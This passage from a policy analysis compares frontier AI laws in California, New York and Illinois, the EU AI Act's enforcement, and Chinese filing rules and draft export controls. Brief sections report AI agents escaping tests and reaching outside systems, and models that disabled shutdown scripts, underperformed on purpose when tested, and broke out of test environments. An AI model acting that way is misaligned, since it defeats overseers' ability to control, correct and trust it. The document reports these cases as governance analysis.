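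Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Because the audit checks compliance with the law, and the law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, a developer with a lenient framework could pass.

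Illinois also prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details. The bill gives the state emergency management agency no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

SB 813 and AB 1405 put no new duty on developers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish safety standards. The final law gives that work to an existing agency. It also states that developers do not have to hire an auditor (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). A developer could still want an audit, because a court can consider one as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from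 doing these audits starting in 2029 and stops auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Together, the laws could make a later audit requirement easier to enforce.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act and Illinois copied the result

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than California's in one important way. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that it would have prohibited developers from releasing any model they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This came close to level 3, except that the company would have made the judgement instead of the state.

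Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, only after the legislature agreed to change it. She wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending law, S8828, which aligned the act with SB 53 and moved its start to January 2027. Latham & Watkins' comparison lists no ban on release in the final version.

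The negotiations also lowered the fines. The maximum for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written articles. In return, New York got a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law and can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California has no such office. The New York office could make the law more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

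The states borrowed wording from each other's bills. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a "safety and security protocol", as did the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025. California's SB 53 replaced this with a "frontier AI framework", and by February 2026 a new Illinois bill, SB 3312, had adopted that term. Illinois's SB 315 then copied whole passages from SB 53. Both require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and list the same ten topics in the same order.

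Illinois copied from New York as well as California. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its higher fine for repeat violations and its fees for developers all match New York's law. Its audit duty was in SB 1047 and in Didech's 2025 bill, but neither California nor New York enacted it. Illinois could therefore use a text that developers already knew and add one demanding provision.

Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that, according to Baker Botts, includes some of this wording from California's laws. The bill also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A company that already complies with SB 53 would naturally prefer federal rules in the same terms.

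### Why states could act before Congress

All three states had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers. A bill normally needs only a simple majority in each chamber, with no equivalent of the US Senate's filibuster. Outside the legislature, the governor was the main person who could block a bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the legislature did not override him.

A governor from the majority party still has reasons to bargain. Newsom in California and Hochul in New York both rejected strict provisions and later signed weaker laws. But a bill's sponsor in these states had to satisfy one main veto player, while a sponsor in Congress has to satisfy several.

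One-party control explains less in Illinois. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, so it would probably have passed under divided government too. The Daily Herald reports that late amendments answered concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others by clarifying who could act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

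Large states also have leverage because developers want to sell in their markets. California, New York and Illinois have three of the five largest state economies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, and the New York and Illinois laws cover models that companies deploy or operate in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply with SB 53 unless it also gave up its customers in California, and losing them would cost far more than publishing a safety framework. This makes a threat to leave less credible and helps explain why a state where developers are based could legislate. The threat would be more credible against limits on training, because a company can train a model in another state and still sell it everywhere.

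Federal inaction gave state politicians a further reason to act. When Newsom signed SB 813, its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). In case Congress does act, SB 53 and SB 315 let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, which in Illinois would have to include outside audits. Federal inaction can explain why states saw a need for these laws, but it affects all fifty states equally, so it cannot explain why these three acted when most have no frontier law.

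### Do these laws pass because they are cheap for large developers?

A rival explanation is that states pass frontier laws when those laws require little that large developers do not already do. The findings in California's SB 53 are good evidence for this, because the legislature wrote there that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". A company can meet the law's duty to report on a new model by including the information in its system card, the document developers already publish about a model's abilities and risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins told developers with compliance programmes for California and New York that Illinois would require no "significant new outlay" for more than a year.

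The fines are also small. A large developer has annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%, or $300 million. A court could impose penalties for several violations, but even ten would cost such a company only 0.1% of its revenue.

The provisions that states dropped fit the same pattern. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have banned releasing dangerous models, but neither state enacted the ban. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 (Daily Herald).

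Illinois is the main evidence against this explanation, because its law goes beyond the common practice of publishing a framework and requires an annual audit with a public report. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to have both the technical expertise and the independence the law requires. Even so, developers got more than a year to prepare, and Anthropic's concerns helped shape the final text. The audit is probably still affordable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

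SB 53 also demands more from some companies than from others. According to the same legislative finding, not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. A developer that already published detailed safety reports had little to lose from the law and could gain, because less careful rivals would now have to spend money on the same work. This may be partly why Anthropic endorsed it. Besides requiring publication, the law protects whistleblowers by limiting what a company can do to employees who report dangers to the attorney general.

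Low cost to developers helps explain why state laws have stayed at levels 1 and 2, but it explains less well why Congress has passed nothing. A federal copy of SB 53 would cost developers just as little, and it has not become law. The number of veto players and the dispute over preemption better explain why states have acted and Congress has not.

Legislators did not vote only for low-cost bills. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill restricting the release of models, but one governor stopped the bill and the other had the restrictions removed. Governors may be more cautious than individual legislators because they answer for jobs and tax revenue across the whole state. This explanation is plausible, but two bills are too few to establish a pattern.

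The results only modestly support the idea that host states protect their industry. California, the host state, stayed at level 1, while Illinois, where no leading developer has its headquarters, reached level 2. But New York hosts no leading developer either, and its final law is also at level 1. Being a host state probably helped keep California's law weak, but California still passed one.

### What the 2026 state elections changed

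In November 2026 Democrats won six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30 in total and their first majority of governorships since 2011. They also took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, who think states may move faster than Congress. More states now have the one-party control that California, New York and Illinois had when they legislated, and they can copy a tested text instead of writing their own. The candidates' promises are weaker evidence that these states will regulate frontier models. Many promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, which could take up a legislature's whole session.

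California will also have a new governor in January 2027, because term limits prevented Newsom from running again. His successor could accept an audit requirement or a limit on releases that Newsom would have rejected, or could protect the industry more than he did.

Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could sue a developer under existing law, as California's has done, without waiting for their legislatures to pass new laws.

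## Why did the EU legislate first, and how far will it enforce?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53. The Act also goes further than the American state laws because it lets a regulator take a model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, originally drafted it as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI, and legislators added the rules for advanced models during almost three years of negotiation.

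### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. It would have imposed strict duties on software for screening job applicants but none on spam filters, as Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group where Uuk works, pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

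The Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed rules for the models themselves. By the end of that year the Council had agreed that the models' providers should have some duties. Parliament went further in June 2023 with a tiered set of rules for "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. Uuk, whose institute lobbied for these rules, argues that ChatGPT made an already known problem impossible to ignore. The dates support him, since Slovenia and France made their proposals before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and Parliament went further after it.

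In November 2023, weeks before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany were thinking of their own developers: Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France had pressed for rules on models. France's change of position is some of the best evidence that having a developer to protect makes a government less willing to restrict AI.

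France, Germany and Italy needed only one more state to block the law. The Council decides such laws by qualified majority, and at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block one. These three have about 47%. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules but applied the demanding ones only to the most capable models. This suited Mistral, which had released only fairly small models by then.

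### What providers of the most capable models must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models information about them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers have only the last two duties. Stricter duties apply to any model with "systemic risk", whether open or closed.

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the extracts in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU does not add a revenue test.

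A provider can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability alone should not be enough to establish that risk, because a model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose one. If courts agreed, a provider could cite its safeguards to avoid the duties meant to check those safeguards.

Providers of models with systemic risk must:

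- notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model;
- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control or help with chemical and biological attacks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model against cyberattack and theft.

The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, agreeing to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

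Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that providers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On her reading, the Act contains a level 2 duty as well as its level 3 powers. But three advocacy groups complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

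### From information requests to fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a series of increasingly forceful options:

1. **Compliance dialogue.** The AI Office discusses problems with a provider informally. The European Commission calls this its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.
2. **Request for information.** The Commission requires documents and answers by a deadline, and can fine a provider for misleading ones.
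3. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the Office can demand access to the model and test it.
4. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
5. **Fines.** The ceiling is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

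The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

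On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened that year and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Both companies had told the Commission in advance about the breaches they disclosed publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. However, OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers.

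In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fine under the model rules.

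The Commission could take years to impose a fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would last until around the end of 2028, when today's models will probably be obsolete. The Commission may get faster results by demanding specific safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

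Pandit also sees a weakness in the power to restrict a model's sale, because a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. The power is even weaker against incidents like the Hugging Face breach, because withdrawing a product from European customers would not have stopped agents inside OpenAI's own test.

### Why testing before release is a grey area

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Product-safety laws often work this way. A toy maker can test prototypes in its workshop, and its legal duties begin when it sells the toy. But an AI agent with internet access can harm people outside the company while its developer is still testing it.

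The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The duty to notify supports this reading, because it applies while a model is still in development. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

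If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, a developer could break the law by running a badly contained test, even if nothing escaped. On the official's account, the Commission could act only after an escape. Bloomberg's sources suggested a third approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

Some legal scholars doubt that the Act reaches this far. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is built around events such as "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that a model used only inside a company falls outside the Act unless the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. It also warns against reading the law so narrowly that it excludes all internal use of general-purpose models, since the Act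 would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but miss its most capable ones.

The uncertainty also affects incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. If the Commission fines a company over a test, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide how far the Act reaches. The Commission therefore has a reason to start with a strong case, because a defeat would limit its authority to released models until legislators changed the law.

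### What the EU delayed in 2026 and what it kept

While the Commission prepared to enforce the model rules, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package delayed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit scoring. These duties were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

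The official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the guidance and technical standards they needed, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission was partly responsible, because it had missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining which uses count as high-risk (Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026)). The heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

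Parliament backed its opening position in March by 569 votes to 45. Talks with the member states later broke down for a time, mainly over AI in machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Parliament passed the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Digital Watch, *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*). The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while the liberal Renew group and two far-right groups wanted deeper cuts (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

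The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations. The EU gave more time to manufacturers and employers, many of them European, but kept the rules that fall most heavily on a few American developers. This is consistent with governments protecting their own industries. But the EU also had a practical reason to treat the two sets of rules differently, because the model rules already applied and had a finished Code of Practice, whereas the standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

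### Why the EU and not another government?

The EU had few frontier AI developers, which made its law easier to pass, and France's change of position suggests that this mattered. But a lack of developers only removes one reason to oppose a law. It doesn't explain why the EU wanted one, since most countries have no frontier developer and most have not passed a frontier AI law.

Part of the reason the EU legislated first is its power over its single market. Its treaties let it replace differing national rules that would obstruct trade between member states, and a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in all 27. The EU also avoided a dispute like the American one over preemption, because in 2021 the member states had almost no AI laws to defend. It also has leverage over companies based elsewhere because it controls access to a market of about 450 million people.

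The EU's procedure also helped. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office. No single government could veto the legislation, and the EU has no equivalent of a presidential veto or the filibuster.

Europe's precautionary legal tradition, which allows regulators to act before science has proved a harm, is a weaker explanation for the Act, though some people favour it. A cautious legislator would probably have started with the most powerful models, but the 2021 proposal left them out, and most uses of AI still face few or no duties under the Act. The approach is not uniquely European either. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that laws in South Korea and Vietnam also treat AI as a product to be made safe, though these came later and may be partly modelled on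 the EU's.

### Fear of falling behind and pressure from Washington

European leaders now worry more about dependence on foreign AI than they did when they negotiated the Act. At a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, they held their first in-depth discussion of the subject. Von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). She expected about €30 billion for the EU's AI factories and gigafactories, publicly supported computing centres. A paper prepared for the summit listed computing power, advanced models, chips and cloud services as areas where Europe relies on outside suppliers (InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026)).

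Europe's dependence on American models makes the Commission's strongest power, ordering a recall, hard to use. Recalling a leading American model would also harm the European companies and public offices that rely on it. The threat would be more credible if Europe had good models of its own, but European governments would then have developers to protect, as France did in 2023.

The EU also faces pressure from the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. His ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September 2026 that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

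The effect of these threats is unclear. They may have encouraged the Omnibus, but European companies also wanted a delay. The threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). The Commission will most likely open formal cases and demand better containment of tests, and it may impose a fine later. It will probably not order a recall unless a released model causes serious harm in Europe.

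### The push for a global agreement

EU officials also worry that other governments will not follow. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the general declaration on cooperation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In September 2026 Virkkunen said the EU would keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition and keep applying its own rules in the meantime (mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին* (2026)). The EU had just offered its support for a plan, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for an international AI safety body.

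The Commission stepped up this effort after the US midterms. It hopes that a weakened Trump and an American backlash against technology companies will make a deal easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen is pursuing a deal through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with the new Congress but expects it to take time. However, the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds majority, so a binding treaty would need Trump's cooperation as well as Republican votes.

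In November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that calls for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The vote is only weak evidence that members would accept strict limits on AI development. The resolution is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes, and most of it concerns the use of AI in EU institutions and elections. It also asks the EU to expand its own AI technology.

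The EU has applied its existing rules despite the worry about acting alone, because those rules bind every company that sells a model in Europe. That worry would matter much more for a level 4 limit on training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train their models outside the EU, so a European limit would mainly bind Mistral and the competitors that European leaders want to build.

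## What does China restrict, and what does it leave free?

China is a host state like the United States, with developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI close behind the American leaders. Its regulators review AI services before the public can use them, and in October 2026 they proposed licences for exporting the most advanced AI technology. But China does not limit how powerful a model a company may train.

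### How rules appear without a vote in the legislature

Chinese AI rules usually begin with the Communist Party's leaders, who set general aims in speeches and party decisions. Ministries then write binding measures, and expert committees work out technical standards. The legislature, the National People's Congress, passes a statute last, if at all.

Ministries can act quickly because older statutes already give them broad powers. The Foreign Trade Law, for example, lets the Ministry of Commerce and other departments set and revise the list of technologies that companies may not freely export, as the ministry explained to reporters in October. Consultations can also be short. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on supplying data for AI and gave the public ten days to comment, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

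Many of the technical standards come from TC260, a national cybersecurity committee. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes a chain from the CAC to the committee's frameworks, then to national standards, industry-specific rules and finally companies' own procedures. Most standards are officially voluntary, but a company has little choice about following one that a regulator uses to judge its application.

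China's system has fewer formal veto players than the American or European one, since a ministry doesn't need votes from an opposition party or consent from member states. It still has to deal with other ministries and the industry. The Ministry of Commerce said it consulted research institutes and trade bodies, and listened to major companies, before publishing its October proposal.

### What a public AI service needs before launch

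The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies put into effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes any popular chatbot, has to go through several steps:

1. The provider tests its model and training data against the national standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
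2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for annotating training data.
3. The provincial office checks the file and the service, then passes them to the CAC in Beijing for a decision on registration.
4. The provider also files details of its algorithm with the CAC. After launch it has to label AI-generated content and remove illegal material.

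A provider cannot lawfully open such a service to the public without this filing, so it works like a level 3 licence. Officials, however, call it filing rather than licensing.

A technical document that TC260 issued in 2024 shows what the tests measure. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. These include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of the questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% in another. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive topic.

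These rules affect training only through data. Providers must use lawful data, and the 2024 document tells them to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The rules don't limit computing power or a model's abilities, and they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A Chinese company could run a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach without registering the model first.

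Enforcement has also concentrated on content. It intensified in 2026, mainly because of the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 6 of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, which companies could export only with a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

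The bans cover technology that the government considers too dangerous or too sensitive to leave the country. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists four kinds:

- AI that generates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance agents for use in those same sensitive settings;
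- large models trained on China's "core data";
- systems that check whether content is genuine in order to manage risks from sending Chinese network data abroad.

Core data is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the ban on cyber tools also covers high success rates at escaping sandboxes and at self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers.

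Licences would apply to a much wider range, including tools for finding software vulnerabilities, advanced agents, AI chip designs and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would also need one. The developer would be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met further safety conditions, or if the data was already lawfully public.

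#### Three tests for a frontier model

The most important licensing requirement covers the core technology of frontier models. It includes model weights, source code, architecture designs, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods for training or running a model more efficiently. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
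- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten.

The first threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If compute were the only test, the controls would cover none of the models they seem aimed at.

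The parameter test catches more of them because of how Chinese developers build their models. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the model works on any given token. This saves computing power, which is scarce in China because of US limits on chip exports. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses about 95 billion of them for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so the amount of text needed to reach 10²⁶ operations would be:

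- with 95 billion parameters in use: 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 175 trillion tokens
- with all 2.4 trillion in use: 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 trillion tokens

A compute threshold would therefore miss a very large model of this kind unless its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including this one and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers could still avoid the test by building a model slightly below the cutoff.

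The ranking test is the vaguest, and the draft names no official ranking. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, so a fairly weak but popular model could be covered. The test's one advantage is that, unlike fixed numbers, it stays current as the frontier advances.

#### What happens to open-weight models

Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run or modify the models. The draft would treat a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The Ministry of Commerce described the main cases in its answers to reporters, which appear in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

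| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
| From weights or papers already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Possible automatic licence |
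| From a copy installed on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry promised that automatic licences would let companies export as soon as they report. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue, but thinks the ministries can now delay or block them.

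The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to release a model's weights before the final rules take effect, because a later licence requirement does not apply to weights that are already public.

#### What already applies, and what is still a draft

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register any transfer of the 40 technologies with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, including transfers that were already under way. The duty applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add further cases. Companies report the technology's recipient, destination and purpose, and how much they expect to earn, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

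ChinaTalk found no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing. This suggests that the registration requirement has not yet stopped ordinary releases, although state media had an interest in reporting cases that went smoothly.

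The proposed bans and licences were not yet in force on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. Public consultation had ended on 15 November. Some developers have reacted anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model.

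If the ministries adopt the draft, it will give the state a level 3 power over transfers abroad. A company could still train a model above all three thresholds and use it in China without an export licence.

### Framework 3.0 and human control

TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, a month before the export proposal. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The framework has no penalties of its own but is a good guide to which risks future standards will address.

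TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a principle on preventing loss of control, which calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may fail to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. The Sanders and Casar bill in Washington raises the same concern about recursive self-improvement.

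The framework describes AI models that have changed or disabled shutdown scripts after users ordered them to stop, models that have performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and models that have broken out of a test environment and entered real systems. According to OhmyNews, an appendix recommends that each AI agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve high-risk actions, and that operators cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it.

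The same document makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance. Besides dangerous models, its list of risks includes illegal information, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software.

China may next adopt binding rules on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first such standard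 in the world.

### The safety rules announced in November

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models from development to use. The rules would cover data, computing power and algorithms, and include safety standards and ethical guidelines. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more carefully and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*.

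A duty to disclose incidents would be level 1, and it could cover development inside companies, which the registration rules largely do not cover. Its effect would depend on details the NDRC has not publicly settled. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press coverage, found no completed rules or start date. Wang also promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under lighter rules. He said the government would keep encouraging open AI until at least 2030.

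### Why China still has no comprehensive AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Wang's announcement doesn't necessarily mean the government has revived the law, because officials also use the word "legislation" for administrative regulations and ministry rules.

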